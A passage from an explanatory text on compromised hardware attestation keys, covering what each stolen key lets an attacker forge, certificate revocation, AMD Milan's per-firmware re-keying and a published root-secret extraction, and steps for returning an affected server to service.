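| One chip's attestation key | That chip | Fix the flaw and change the key, or revoke its certificate |
| One chip's permanent secret | That chip, with any firmware | Revoke its certificate and normally replace the chip |
| A test key shared by many products | Startup software on all of them | Replace the key on every machine |
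| A factory key that certifies GPUs | Any number of GPUs that were never made | Revoke the factory's certificate and recertify the genuine GPUs |
| A manufacturer's root key | Any product certified under it | Install a new root in every verifier and recertify the products |

The first two rows are more serious than they look. If a verifier accepts any genuine chip, a thief can use one chip's key on a thousand false servers. A verifier can limit the damage to one false server by checking chips against a list of expected chips and raising an alarm when the same identity appears in two places.

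An attacker may not need a copy of the key if an insider can misuse the service that holds it, as in CVE-2026-11836, the Caliptra flaw involving unlock tokens.

### Revoking and replacing keys

To *revoke* a certificate, a manufacturer adds it to a list of certificates that verifiers should reject. This works only if every verifier checks the list and somebody notices the theft, which may leave no trace. Revocation also disables the genuine server, so its owner needs a replacement ready. Revoking a certificate higher up, such as the one NVIDIA uses to certify individual GPUs, would affect every GPU below it.

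*Re-keying* lets the genuine server continue. AMD's EPYC Milan processors do this by giving each firmware version a different secret, from which they make the attestation key. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain the calculation, which in simplified form is

S(v − 1) = H(S(v))

Here S(v) is the secret for version v, and S(255) is the chip's permanent root secret. Firmware version 10 receives S(10). It can compute S(9) by hashing S(10), but it can't compute S(11). An attacker who steals S(10) through a flaw in version 10 can therefore forge reports for version 10 and earlier. Once the owner installs version 11 and the verifier stops accepting older versions, the attacker can no longer use S(10) to forge a report that the verifier will accept.

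Shen and Qin broke this scheme by extracting the root secret, S(255). Their attack uses only software, but it requires control of the host and the ability to rewrite its startup memory. They rewrote that memory through the management controller. An attacker who has S(255) can compute the secret for every version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet.

AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack begins with a vulnerability it had already disclosed. That flaw dates from 2021 and is in read-only code that AMD can't update. The reply is unconvincing, since AMD's protection against the flaw relied on newer firmware having keys that older firmware couldn't compute, and an attacker with the leaked root secret can compute them. The experiment covers only Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so it doesn't show that later processors have the same weakness.

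Re-keying also fails if the original weakness remains. An owner could give a server a new attestation key after a TEE.fail attack, but an attacker who still had access to the memory slot could steal the new key too.

### Returning a server to service

An owner who suspects that a server's key has been stolen should first stop sending the server secrets and change any passwords or decryption keys it has received. Replacing keys doesn't protect model weights that somebody has already copied. The owner should also review earlier attestation results. If nobody knows when the key was stolen, any report since the server left the factory could have come from another machine posing as it.

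Shen and Qin warn that attackers could use the 2021 flaw to plant code in Milan servers before delivery, and they repeat AMD's advice to rewrite the startup memory with an official firmware image. Using separate equipment for this is safer than going through the management controller, which may itself be compromised. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware found in HPE controllers in 2021, which faked firmware upgrades and stayed in place.

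The owner then needs evidence that the repair worked. After Google researchers reported a flaw in how AMD processors load low-level code, AMD released an update that a protected virtual machine can confirm through attestation. That confirmation is useful only if the attestation key is still safe. If an attacker has the chip's root secret, a fake machine can report the update just as convincingly, and the owner has to replace the processor.

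Finally, the owner should register the server's new keys over a direct connection, with two people present, and remove the old ones from every verifier's list. If any verifier still lists the old keys, the thief can use them with that verifier.
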